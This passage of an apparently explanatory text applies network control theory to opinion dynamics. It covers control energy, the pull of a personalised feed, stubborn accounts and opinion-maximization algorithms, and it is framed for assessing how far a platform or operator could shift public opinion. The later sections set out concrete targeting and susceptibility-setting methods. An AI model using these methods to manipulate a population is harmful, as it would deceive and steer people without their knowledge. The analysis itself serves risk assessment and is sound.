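A high driver fraction does not mean that public opinion is safe. By the simple matching, four of the five people in Rosa's star are driver nodes, which is 80%, as in a gene-regulation network. But if each follower gives half their weight to Rosa and half to their own current opinion, an operator who permanently raises Rosa's opinion by 0.10 will eventually raise the other four by 0.10 too. The operator cannot choose a different opinion for each follower, but does not need to do so to win a vote.

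A low fraction is not a reliable sign of danger either. If the goal is to control only the average opinion, a signal to any one person can move it to any value, because that person's opinion is part of the average. But if nobody listens to that person, raising the average by 0.01 in a population of a million would require raising their opinion by 10,000.

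## How much effort full control would take

A network can pass Kalman's test and still be impossible to steer in practice, because the test allows signals of any size. Control energy measures how difficult the steering is.

### Control energy and the Gramian

The control energy of a plan is the sum of its squared signals, over every driven person and every step:

E = Σ_t Σ_k v_k(t)²

The name comes from machines and circuits, where the square of a force or voltage is often proportional to the power used. For opinions, the quantity is just a measure of effort. Pushing one person across the whole scale in one step takes 1 unit of effort, and so do a hundred pushes of 0.1.

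Many plans can reach the same target. If z lists the shift the operator wants in each person's opinion, the cheapest plan costs

E = zᵀ G⁻¹ z, where G = HHᵀ + M HHᵀ Mᵀ + M² HHᵀ (M²)ᵀ + …

Here ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and the sum has one term for each step of the plan. G, the controllability Gramian, records how strongly the signals reach each pattern of shifts, such as "everyone up together" or "Sam up, Tess down". (Most papers call it W, but here W is the influence network.) Each eigenvalue of G is the squared shift that one unit of energy produces in one such pattern. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, belongs to the hardest pattern, where a shift of total squared size 1 takes 1/λ_min units of energy. If λ_min is zero, the network fails Kalman's test. If it is positive but tiny, the network passes, but hardly any real operator could supply the energy that the hardest pattern requires.

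The energy needed to move Sam without moving Tess, Rosa's other follower, depends heavily on the two followers' self-weights. When these were 0.2 and 0.6, raising Sam by 0.10 and leaving Tess in place took an energy of 0.13. When they were 0.50 and 0.51, the same result took 504. Allowing unlimited steps lowers that only to about 167, and even the plan with the smallest swings has to swing Rosa's opinion by five times the width of the scale. If Rosa normally stands at 0.5 and can swing by 0.5 either way, the operator can never move Sam by more than about 0.01 without moving Tess.

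### A chain of ten people

Control also takes high energy when it has to reach people far from those the operator influences directly. In an example adapted from *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013), ten people form a chain. The operator sets the first person's opinion directly. Everyone else gives half their weight to the opinion of the person before them and half to their own innate view.

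The chain passes Kalman's test because the operator can send ten signals in a row, starting with the one meant for the tenth person, so that all ten arrive at the same moment. But every link halves the signal, so moving the first person across the whole scale moves the tenth by (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002, of the scale.

| Person | Shift when the first person moves by 1 | Signal needed to move this person by 1 | Energy |
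|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4th | 0.125 | 8 | 64 |
| 7th | 0.016 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 10th | 0.002 | 512 | 262,144 |

To move the tenth person all the way, the operator would need a signal 512 times the maximum on the scale. Sending the signal for longer would not help, because nobody in the chain gives weight to their own current opinion and so the effect does not accumulate. Holding the first person at the top of the scale forever raises the tenth person's opinion by only 0.002.

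The length of the chain matters only because people are stubborn. If each person repeated the view of the one before, the signal would arrive at full strength, and moving the tenth person would take a signal equal to the scale. If each person gave a weight of 0.9 to the person before and 0.1 to their own innate view, it would take a signal 2.6 times the scale.

### Why a few driven people are not enough

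Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that something similar happens in any stable network with symmetric influence, meaning that each person in a pair gives the other the same weight. If the operator drives m of the N people, then

worst-case energy ≥ (1 − μ²) / μ^(2(⌈N/m⌉ − 1))

where μ, the largest eigenvalue of M in absolute size, is the fraction of the slowest-fading pattern that survives each step, and ⌈N/m⌉ is N/m rounded up. The reason is a matter of counting. Signals to m people add at most m new patterns per step, so covering all N patterns takes at least N/m steps, and by then the earliest signals have faded. The energy therefore grows exponentially with the ratio of network size to driven people.

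Suppose 1,000 people each have a peer weight of 0.4, as Maya, Noor and Olek did once the feed was added. If influence is symmetric, μ is also 0.4.

| People driven, out of 1,000 | Worst-case energy is at least |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 5.3 |
| 250 | 205 |
| 100 | 12 million |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁷⁸ |

If people listened to each other more, with a peer weight of 0.8, the bound for 100 driven people would drop to 20.

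The same result also gives the minimum number of people an operator must drive to keep the energy below a fixed ceiling, and that number grows in proportion to the network. With a peer weight of 0.4, the operator must drive at least 28% of the population for a ceiling of 100, and at least 12% for a ceiling of a million. By contrast, one signal can be enough for structural controllability.

Influence between real people is rarely symmetric. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (Bof, Baggio and Zampieri, 2015) proves a bound that also covers the DeGroot model, provided that everyone's influence can eventually reach everyone else and that people give some weight to their own opinion. Its main factor is σ₂^(N/m), where N/m is the number of people for each one driven and σ₂ is a number below 1 that is larger when differences of opinion fade more slowly.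 The bound multiplies this factor by the ratio of the largest social power in the network to the smallest, which is 1.5 for the three friends. A network of near-equals is therefore hard to control from a few people. Very unequal networks might be easier to control, but the exponential factor soon outweighs the inequality as N/m grows. With σ₂ at 0.5, a million-to-one ratio of social power offsets that factor only up to about 20 people for each one driven.

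*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, rings in which influence runs much more strongly in one direction than the other. A controller can steer such a ring from a single node, with effort that does not grow with the size of the ring. In an opinion network, this would require people who pass on what they hear almost unchanged, like the chain of repeaters above.

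Distance also explains much of the variation between targets within one network. In *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (Klickstein and Sorrentino, 2018), the energy needed to move one node by acting on another grows exponentially with the number of links between them. Several equally short routes lower it, and most pairs of nodes in the networks tested needed around a tenth of the energy a single path would require. This reduction may be smaller for opinions. The links in the paper's networks all have the same strength, so an extra route adds influence, whereas a person who listens to more people divides the same peer weight among them.

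A low driver-node count looks much less alarming once the energy needed for control is considered. In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) simulated random networks of 100 nodes, found the minimum set of driver nodes for each, and checked whether a computer working at reasonable precision could steer the network through them. In networks that averaged six or eight links per node and needed the fewest drivers, the computer almost always failed. With fewer drivers, each has to steer a longer chain of nodes, which takes more energy. Adding a few signals at well-chosen points along the chains greatly reduced the energy needed.

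An operator who drives only a few people still has some control. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) found that the energies needed to steer different patterns fall into bands, and that the lowest band contains as many patterns as there are driven people. Someone who drives 100 accounts can therefore steer about 100 patterns with modest effort, and only the rest take a prohibitive amount. The freedom to give each person a different opinion is what requires so much effort. Bringing everyone to one shared opinion can take especially little, since in a connected network without stubbornness it requires influence over only one person (*Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves*, 2020).

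### Reaching a few people at each step

A campaign may be able to reach anyone, but only a few people at a time. For example, a candidate visits one town after another, and a company can hand out only so many free samples each week. *Controllability of Network Opinion in Erdős-Rényi Graphs Using Sparse Control Inputs* (Joseph, Nettasinghe and colleagues, 2020) studies this case in the DeGroot model. At each step, the operator can shift the opinions of at most s of the N people by any amount, and it can choose different people each time.

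If s equals N, the operator can always reach any set of opinions. If s is smaller, it must also be at least N minus the rank of M. This is because each round of influence erases some differences in opinion, such as those between people who listen to the same sources with the same weights, so the operator has to create those differences in the last step. In Rosa's star with no self-weights, M has rank 1, so the operator must be able to push four of the five people at once.

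Joseph and colleagues then generated 1,000 random networks for each setting to see how often they met the conditions. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, where every pair of people has the same chance of a link, larger networks were more often controllable. When that chance was 20%, nearly all networks with more than about 30 people were controllable. In power-law graphs, which have a few large hubs and are closer to real social media, the probability of being controllable fell as the network grew, probably because these graphs contain many people whose only link is to the same hub, like Rosa's followers.

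The Erdős–Rényi result implies that an operator who reaches a handful of people at a time can almost surely control a very large network, provided there is no limit on how strong its pushes can be. Ballotta and colleagues show that such an operator may need at least N/s steps, where N is the number of people in the network and s is the number reached at each step. For a million people, reached a thousand at a time, that is at least 1,000 steps. If a step is a day, the effects of the first pushes have to last for nearly three years while people average away their differences, so those pushes would have to be enormous.

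### Driving everyone

The exponential disappears when every person receives their own signal. In the step-by-step model, H is then the identity table, and so is the first term of G. The later terms can only add to it, so λ_min is at least 1 and the worst-case energy is at most 1, whatever the size of the network. The operator can achieve this by waiting until the last step and then pushing each person exactly the remaining distance to their target.

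Yan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for continuous change in undirected networks. In a network of N nodes, the energy needed for the hardest pattern grows roughly as e^N when one node is driven and as e^(N/N_D) when N_D nodes are driven. When all nodes are driven, it grows more slowly than the network, as N^(1/(γ−1)) if the number of links per node follows a power law with exponent γ above 2. For a million people and γ = 3, that is about a thousand, or a thousandth per person, up to a constant factor. They tested these relationships on real networks, including an Israeli social network, the users of an online forum and the interlocking boards of Norwegian companies. With one driven node, the energies for different patterns spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

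An operator may not need to influence every user directly. Ballotta and colleagues report that Alizadeh Darbandi and colleagues studied brain networks of 90 regions and found that driving about 10% of the regions took about as much effort as driving all of them, provided that every other region was directly linked to a driven one. Whether the same holds for opinions depends on how much weight people give to the neighbours whom the operator influences directly.

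### Keeping the push within the scale

A personalised feed is limited by how strongly it can push each user, not by a shortage of driver nodes or by distance in the network, because it already drives every user directly. The feed's stance u_i must stay between 0 and 1, so with a feed weight of 0.1, switching that stance from complete opposition to complete support moves the user's opinion by only 0.1 in one step. Opinions must also stay on the scale, which rules out plans that overshoot it and then correct.

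Classical control theory assumes no limit on how large a single push can be. Control energy does not show whether a plan respects such a limit, because it measures total effort, not the size of any single push. Ballotta and colleagues note that standard methods for choosing signals to a few nodes at a time do not account for these limits, and list this as an open problem. Limits also matter for an operator that changes who listens to whom. *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks* (2024) proves that if control over the links is bounded, there are always situations in which some target cannot be reached.

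Bounded pushes do not always prevent control, however. Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues (2026), in *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics*, model a planner who pushes everyone towards the same target, closing some fraction of each person's remaining gap at every step. Opinions never leave the scale, and all of them converge on the target. The effort that suffices is

Σ_i (1/h_i) × ln(initial gap / final gap)

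where h_i is how strongly person i responds to the planner. For 1,000 people with a responsiveness of 0.1, reducing the largest gap from 0.5 to 0.05 takes about 23,000 units of effort, or 23 per person. Twice as many people need twice the effort, which is nothing like the exponential growth above.

This works because nobody in that model has a lasting innate opinion for the planner to keep resisting. In the working equation, people do. Setting x_i(t+1) equal to x_i(t) and solving for u_i gives the stance that would hold person i at a chosen opinion x_i:

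u_i = (x_i − a_i s_i − b_i × peer average) / c_i

Suppose an operator wants to hold Maya at 0.60. Her innate opinion is 0.2, and her weights are a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. Even if Noor is already at 0.60, which makes Maya's peer average 0.60, the feed would have to show Maya a stance of (0.60 − 0.10 − 0.24) / 0.1 = 2.6. No post has that stance, because stances range from 0 to 1. The energy measure does not reflect this limit. Compared with a neutral feed at 0.5, the push is only 0.21, with an energy of 0.044 per step. An assessor can run the same calculation for every user in a proposed target, and if any answer falls outside 0 to 1, the feed cannot hold the population there.

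## How stubbornness limits the reach of a constant push

A feed that cannot hold Maya at 0.60 can still move her part of the way, and the working equation gives the exact distance. A feed's pull on a person is the amount their final opinion rises when the feed switches permanently from full opposition (u = 0) to full support (u = 1). If the pull is 0.2, the person's final opinion is one fifth the feed's stance and four fifths a mix of their own and other people's innate opinions.

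### The pull formula

Take the simplest case, in which everyone has the same a, b and c and the feed shows everyone the same stance. When the feed switches, the first round raises every opinion by c. By the second round, everybody's peers have risen by c. Each person's weights on their peers sum to 1, so each peer average has also risen by exactly c, whoever the peers are, and this adds b × c. The third round adds b² × c, and so on:

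pull = c (1 + b + b² + …) = c / (1 − b) = c / (a + c)

The feed's pull does not depend on W, so it is the same in a network of hubs, a ring or a network where everyone is connected to everyone else. It depends only on the ratio of stubbornness to feed weight. If the two are equal, the feed accounts for half of the final opinion.

With the invented values a = 0.30, b = 0.65 and c = 0.05, the pull is 0.05/0.35 = 1/7, so a constant push moves each person about 14% of the way to the target. Experimenters can estimate real values. The direct effect is only 0.05, but peers multiply it by 1/(1 − b), or about 2.86, because each person also hears from others whom the feed has moved. The three friends had a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, which gives a pull of 1/6. This matches the 0.17 gap between their average under full support (0.49) and under full opposition (0.32).

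A platform that normally shows a balanced feed, u = 0.5, can gain only half of this by switching to full support. With a pull of 1/7, the switch raises every opinion by 0.07. Only people whose mix of innate opinions lies between 0.42 and 0.50 change sides.

Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, explain the formula another way, using a random walk to trace a final opinion back to its origin. A walk that starts at Maya ends at her innate opinion with probability a and at the feed with probability c. With probability b, it moves to someone she attends to, where the same three options apply. At every stop, the odds of ending at the feed rather than at an innate opinion are c to a, so the walk eventually ends at the feed with probability c/(a + c).

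Out, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, derive an equivalent formula for a media source that reaches everyone in a network where each person has d friends. Each person gives a weight of 1 to their innate opinion, 1 to each friend, and β times that total to the source. The pull is then

β(d + 1) / (1 + β(d + 1))

With β = 0.05, this is 0.35 for people with 10 friends and 0.83 for people with 100. The source's share of attention is the same for both, but the innate opinion's share falls from 0.087 to 0.009 because the additional friends take up more of the attention. It seems implausible that following ten times as many accounts makes people nine times less stubborn, so an assessor who borrows numbers from a model of this kind should check for this assumption.

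### How long the push takes

With no stubbornness, the pull is c/(0 + c) = 1, so everyone eventually adopts the source's opinion, as the DeGroot model predicts for any constant source. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves that a single person who never changes their mind brings everyone else to their opinion even in a variant where each person's opinion is a random yes or no.

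The feed moves opinion toward its target slowly, however. With c = 0.05 and b = 0.95, each round closes 5% of the remaining distance, so covering half the distance takes about 14 rounds and covering nine tenths takes about 45. A stubborn population stops moving much sooner. The table shows how far the same feed has moved three populations that differ in stubbornness.

| Rounds | a = 0 | a = 0.05 | a = 0.30 |
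|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The first round is identical in all three cases, and the second is nearly so. Early movement reveals the feed weight but almost nothing about where opinions will stop, which makes it hard to extrapolate from a short experiment.

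Ghaderi and Srikant measure convergence time as 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of the slowest-fading pattern of opinions that survives each round. When everyone has the same peer weight, λ equals b, so the convergence time in rounds equals the peer multiplier, 1/(1 − b). If peers amplify a push 20 times, it takes about 20 rounds to have most of its effect.

A feed can shift opinion much faster than a single determined person because it reaches everyone directly. Ghaderi and Srikant show that if all n people in a network listen equally to one another and only one never changes their opinion, the convergence time grows in proportion to n. For a million people, that is on the order of a million rounds. If the determined person is only partly stubborn, the time grows as n², because the crowd first pulls that person towards its own view. In a population with no stubbornness, a feed with a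 weight of 0.05 needs about 20 rounds, regardless of the population's size.

How long a round lasts in calendar time is an open question. Fourteen rounds would take two weeks if people revise their view of a tax once a day, but more than a year if they revise it once a month. Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, warns against using the model's convergence rate to estimate the speed of real influence unless data support it.

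### People who never move

The feed is rarely the only fixed voice. Television channels, parties and committed activists also hold their positions whatever anyone says to them. If each person gives a weight e to such sources, the trail from a final opinion can also end there, and the pull of the feed falls to

c / (a + c + e)

The feed would completely win over a population with no stubbornness, but it moves people only halfway if they give a rival source the same weight as the feed.

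Immovable people inside the network have a similar effect. Suppose a few people never change their views, everyone else has a = 0, b = 0.95 and c = 0.05, and everyone attends equally to everyone. The feed's pull on the others is 0.84 if 1% of people are immovable, 0.51 if 5% are, and 0.34 if 10% are. So 5% is enough to roughly halve the feed's influence on everyone else, provided that the others all listen to the immovable people.

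*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) examines where stubborn people sit in a network. In its model, people meet in pairs at random, and an ordinary person moves part of the way towards the view of whoever they have just met. Stubborn people never change their views. When stubborn people who disagree with each other can influence an ordinary person, directly or through others, that person's opinion keeps fluctuating, and its long-run average is a weighted average of the stubborn people's views.

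One of the paper's examples is a network of two equal halves. Everyone within a half is linked to everyone else in it, a single link joins the halves, and each half contains one stubborn person. With 100 people, almost everyone's long-run average opinion is 98% the view of the stubborn person in their own half and 2% the other stubborn person's view.

The opposite happens in what Acemoglu and colleagues call highly fluid networks, where influence circulates through the whole population much faster than it arrives from the stubborn people. There, most people end up with nearly the same long-run average, whichever stubborn person they happen to be closer to. Large random networks, including ones with hubs and ones with mostly local ties and a few shortcuts, can meet this condition if the stubborn people have a small enough share of the links. (People can still disagree at any given moment,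 since the result concerns their averages over time.)

A media source gets its power from keeping its opinion fixed. Out and colleagues also consider a source that starts with a biased view but then updates like any other user. Influence in their model is mutual, so the source can add at most its own innate opinion to the sum of everyone else's. In a network of a million people, it can raise the average by no more than a millionth. This is a reason to distinguish an operator that holds a stance for months from a popular account that drifts towards its audience.

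### When the network matters

The pull formula assumed that everyone is equally stubborn. Once people differ, it matters a great deal who listens to whom.

This example splits the population into two groups of equal size. The open group has a = 0 and b = 0.95, and the stubborn group has a = 0.60 and b = 0.35. Both have c = 0.05, so the population averages of a, b and c are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the same as in the first example.

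If everyone divides their peer attention equally between the groups, the feed's average pull is the same as before, 0.143. If m is the average pull, the pull on an open person is 0.95m + 0.05 and the pull on a stubborn person is 0.35m + 0.05. Averaging the two gives m = 0.65m + 0.05, so m = 1/7. The open people have no anchor of their own, but they spend half their peer attention on people who do, which limits the feed's pull on them to 0.186.

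If the groups never listen to each other, the formula applies to each one separately. The pull is 0.05/0.05 = 1 on the open group and 0.05/0.65 = 0.077 on the stubborn group, an average of 0.538. The feed is nearly four times as powerful as when the groups listen to each other, even though the people and their weights are the same.

| Peer attention within own group | Pull on open group | Pull on stubborn group | Average |
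|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.186 | 0.100 | 0.143 |
| 90% | 0.406 | 0.094 | 0.250 |
| 99% | 0.853 | 0.081 | 0.467 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.077 | 0.538 |

Most of the increase comes only when the separation is almost complete. At 90% separation, which would already be a very divided society, the average pull is 0.25. Even at 99%, the 1% of attention that open people still give to stubborn ones reduces the feed's pull on open people by about 0.15.

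The average pull also depends on who listens to whom. If everyone in both groups listens only to open people, the pull is 1 on the open group and 0.40 on the stubborn group, for an average of 0.70. If everyone listens only to stubborn people, the average is 0.10. No arrangement of these two groups can produce an average outside that range. In any network, the pull on each person lies between the smallest and largest values of c/(a + c) in the population.

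A population's average stubbornness is not enough to estimate how far a feed could move it. An assessor who put a measured average of 0.30 into the formula would be right about the mixed population but badly wrong about the separated one. The dangerous arrangement is a cluster of persuadable people who hear mostly from one another and from the feed. The average can hide what happens in such a cluster, so it helps to estimate the pull on each group separately.

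The danger also takes time to appear.

| Rounds | Average movement, evenly mixed | Average movement, fully separated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The averages of the mixed and separated populations are exactly equal for the first two rounds. The mixed population then stops moving, while the open half of the separated one keeps moving for dozens of rounds. A push that lasts one short campaign would therefore gain little from the separation, but one that lasts for years could gain most of what the formula allows. That gain also assumes that the open group has no stubbornness. If it had a stubbornness of 0.05, taken from the peer weight, the pull on the open group when separated would be 0.5 instead of 1.

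### How much of the network an assessor needs to know

Nobody can map every link in a real network, but the two-group calculation requires only the share of attention each group gives the other. Several results on random networks suggest that these shares are often enough.

Wang, Xing and Johansson (2024), in *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs*, study a partly stubborn community alongside one with no stubbornness. Each pair of people is linked with a probability that can depend on their communities. Wang and colleagues compare the final opinions in such a network with those in the expected network, where each link is replaced by its probability. As the network grows, the two sets of opinions converge, provided both communities are well connected to the stubborn one. In their simulations, the gap shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of people.

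They also simulated 500-person networks with half the people stubborn, varying the link probabilities within and between the two communities from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of a link between communities had the clearest effect on the discrepancy, which was larger when such links were rare. The shortcut is therefore least reliable for a nearly isolated group of open people, where the feed could gain the most, and the few links between communities need to be counted in that case.

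*Opinion dynamics on non-sparse networks with community structure* (Andreou and Olvera-Cravioto, 2024) extends this kind of approximation to a model with outside media signals and several communities. The approximation works as long as the average number of links per person keeps growing with the network. Very sparse networks need other methods, such as those used in *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks* (Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto, 2022) to study the effect of disruptive, stubborn people on everyone else.

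### Whether innate opinions drift

All of these limits depend on innate opinions staying fixed. That assumption is reasonable over a few weeks but doubtful over a decade. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that media can form innate opinions, and that includes a feed people have used for ten years.

Out and colleagues work out the extreme case, where the opinions people settle on in one period become their innate opinions in the next, so the push accumulates. With a pull of 1/7, opinions move a seventh of the remaining distance to the target each period. They pass the halfway point in the fifth period and have covered 79% of the original distance by the end of the tenth.

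It is probably too strong to assume that current opinions completely replace innate ones every period. A milder assumption is that innate opinions move some fraction of the way toward current opinions each year. If opinions settle within the year, the pull of 1/7 grows as follows.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
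| 50% | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| All | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

Any steady drift of this kind eventually removes the ceiling, though at different speeds. Tian and Wang (2016), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, reach a similar conclusion about groups that discuss a series of related issues and carry part of their earlier views into each new one. A group too stubborn to agree on any single issue can still reach consensus over the series. This happens if one partly stubborn person's opinion can reach all the other partly stubborn people through intermediaries whose views are not completely fixed.

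An opposing source slows the accumulation considerably. Out and colleagues also model two rival sources, one always a set percentage above the current average opinion and the other the same percentage below. With a percentage of 20%, a starting average of 0.5 and a pull of 1/7, the higher source takes 19 periods to lift the average past 0.83 if it reaches everyone. At that point the source's own position hits the top of the scale. The same climb takes 90 periods if the higher source reaches 60% of people and its rival the other 40%, and the average never moves if they reach equal numbers.

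Both papers assume a rule for how innate opinions change instead of estimating one from people, so the right row of the table is unknown. Innate opinions may also be pulled back toward something deeper, such as party loyalty or material interest. They would then drift only part of the way, and the ceiling would rise but not disappear. For a push lasting weeks or months, c/(a + c) is a sensible limit when people are similar or well mixed. For a push lasting many years, an assessor should treat it as the low end of a range and state the rate of drift assumed in any higher estimate.

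## Gains from targeting selected people

An operator who can push every user at no cost doesn't need to choose targets. In the working equation, showing anyone a more supportive stance can only raise opinions, so showing everyone full support produces the highest average opinion. Choosing targets matters when the operator can push only some people, perhaps because reaching each person costs money or because pushing everyone would be easy to notice.

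In a variant of Rosa's star, Rosa also listens to her followers and divides her peer attention equally among Sam, Tess, Umar and Vera. Everyone has a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1. Switching all five people's feeds from full opposition to full support raises the average opinion by 0.20. Switching only Rosa's feed raises it by 0.08, and switching only Sam's raises it by 0.03. Targeting Rosa therefore doubles the expected gain from targeting one person at random, which is 0.04.

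When everyone has the same a, b and c, the general rule is

gain in the average = pull × influence share of the people reached

A person's influence share is the fraction of random walks that stop at that person when the walks start at randomly chosen people and trace opinions back to their origin, as in the previous section. Rosa's share is 40% and each follower's is 15%. If a tenth of a platform's users held half the influence, pushing only them would achieve half of what pushing everyone would. If everyone listened equally to everyone, all shares would be the same and choosing whom to push would gain nothing.

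### Holding a few opinions fixed

Computer scientists call the search for the best targets opinion maximization. *Opinion maximization in social networks* (Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas, 2013) posed the original problem, in which a campaign can persuade k people to express full support permanently and wants to maximize the sum of everyone's final opinions.

Suppose the star has no feed, everyone has a = b = 0.5, and all innate opinions are 0. If the campaign holds Rosa's opinion at 1, each follower settles at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it holds Sam's opinion at 1 instead, Rosa barely moves because she gives Sam only an eighth of her total weight, so the other followers barely move either.

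| Held at 1 | Rosa | Each remaining follower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sam | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Sam and Tess | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Rosa and Sam | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Holding Rosa alone raises the average more than holding two of her followers together. The table also shows diminishing returns, since adding Sam raises the average by 0.28 if the campaign holds nobody else, but by only 0.10 if it already holds Rosa.

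Gionis and colleagues prove that this always happens. They also prove that finding the best k people is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But because of diminishing returns, a simple greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible sum. It picks the person who raises the sum most, recalculates all the opinions, and repeats until it has k people.

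In tests, the greedy method tended to start with people who had many links, especially to people it had not yet picked, and with people who had low innate opinions. On networks of 34 karate club members, 62 dolphins and the characters of *Les Misérables*, it did only slightly better than picking those with the most links.

If nobody in the star gives weight to their own current opinion, the driver nodes are always three of the four followers. Rosa is never one of them, even though she is the best single target for raising the average.

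### Changing innate opinions instead

A campaign might change what people privately think and then let them keep listening to others. In the star, changing Rosa's innate opinion from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.40, and changing Sam's raises it by 0.15. These increases are their influence shares.

The advantage of hubs depends on how stubborn they are. Gionis and colleagues use a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model in which people with more links are less stubborn. With four links, Rosa's stubbornness would be 0.2, while each follower's would still be 0.5. Changing either Rosa's or Sam's innate opinion would then raise the average by 0.20. Gionis and colleagues prove that this equality holds in every network where influence is mutual, because a hub's larger audience exactly offsets the smaller weight the hub gives to its own innate opinion. An assessor therefore needs to know whether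 well-connected people are less stubborn before assuming they are the best people to persuade.

Finding the best targets is easier here than when the campaign holds opinions fixed, because the effects of changing several innate opinions add up. The best k people are therefore those with the k largest individual effects. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions*, found the exact best 64 people in a Twitter network of 41.7 million users and a Sina Weibo network of 58.7 million. Each search took between about 3 and 31 minutes on one processor core, depending on the assumed distribution of stubbornness. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, speed up a related search by sampling only parts of the network. A platform's size therefore does little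 to stop an operator who has the data from finding the best targets.

Many campaigns also have a deadline. *Voting-based Opinion Maximization* (2022) considers opinions on a chosen date, such as election day, instead of the opinions people eventually settle on. The proofs by Gionis and colleagues do not apply here, because they require following each random walk until it stops.

### Placing stubborn accounts

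An operator could also introduce accounts that never change their position, or turn existing users into such accounts. Miyauchi and colleagues describe two versions of this problem, one by Hunter and Zaman using the DeGroot model and one by Yildiz and colleagues using the voter model, in which opinions are yes or no. In both, the operator chooses a limited number of people whose opinions are held at 1, and the greedy method again comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best result. Hunter and Zaman also use a measure of each person's influence to reduce the number of candidates the method must check.

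Placement matters in these models only if someone else is stubborn too, because a single unopposed stubborn account eventually wins over a connected network from any position. Suppose Vera permanently holds 0 and nobody else in the star is at all stubborn. If the operator holds Rosa at 1, then Sam, Tess and Umar end at 1 and the average is 0.80. If it holds Sam at 1 instead, Rosa hears one fixed supporter and one fixed opponent, so she settles at 0.5, as do Tess and Umar, and the average is 0.50. In the voter model, each person's number is the long-run chance that they support the proposal.

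### Making people more or less stubborn

*Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) keeps everyone's innate opinion fixed and varies their stubbornness, which is the weight they give that opinion. It examines how an operator should set each person's stubbornness, within given limits, to make the sum of final opinions as high or as low as possible.

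The effect can depend heavily on whether an operator changes a person's innate opinion or their stubbornness. In one example, the hub of a star network supports a proposal but gives its own innate opinion almost no weight, and everyone else is opposed. Changing one person's innate opinion raises the sum of opinions to only about 1, but making the hub stubborn raises it almost to the number of people in the network. If the hub is instead completely stubborn and opposed, changing any one person's stubbornness has no effect, while changing the hub's innate opinion leads everyone to support the proposal.

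They prove that there is always a best solution that sets each person's stubbornness to the minimum or maximum allowed. This is because, if a person's innate opinion is higher than their current one, making them more stubborn raises their own opinion and, in a connected network, everyone else's too. If their innate opinion is lower, making them more open has the same effect.

The 2018 paper also argued that the problem of minimizing the sum is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, so standard methods can find the bottom. Chan, Liang and Sozio later showed that it isn't convex. Abebe, Chan and colleagues (2020) combine the original work with the correction in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*. They prove that a solution is the best possible if no change to a single person's stubbornness improves it, so an operator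 can find the best solution by adjusting people's stubbornness one person at a time.

To raise opinions, the method works like this:

1. Give everyone the highest stubbornness allowed and calculate where opinions settle.
2. Find anyone whose innate opinion is below their settled opinion, and give that person the lowest stubbornness allowed.
3. Recalculate and repeat until nobody else qualifies.

Each change raises everyone's settled opinion, so people who qualify once still qualify later, and the method never has to reverse a change. A faster variant makes changes before its calculations are exact, so it can make mistakes, but it had to reverse only 168 changes on a network of 65.6 million people.

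Suppose that Rosa's innate opinion is 1, her followers' are 0, and the operator can set anyone's stubbornness between 0.1 and 0.9. With everyone at 0.9, Rosa settles at 0.91 and the followers at 0.09, for an average of 0.25. The followers' innate opinions are below the 0.09 where they settled, so the operator lowers their stubbornness to 0.1. Rosa then settles at 0.99 and the followers at 0.89, which raises the average to 0.91, although nobody's innate opinion has changed.

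The size of this gain depends on how far the operator can change people's stubbornness. If everyone starts at a stubbornness of 0.5, the average opinion is 0.40. An operator who can move stubbornness only between 0.4 and 0.6 can raise that average to 0.54. In the tests on very large networks, nearly everyone's stubbornness could range from 0.001 to 0.999, which is useful for testing an algorithm but implausible for real people. Abebe and colleagues cite research showing that the choice of argument can affect how open a person is, for example when someone responds to official sources, but this effect is far from total control over stubbornness.

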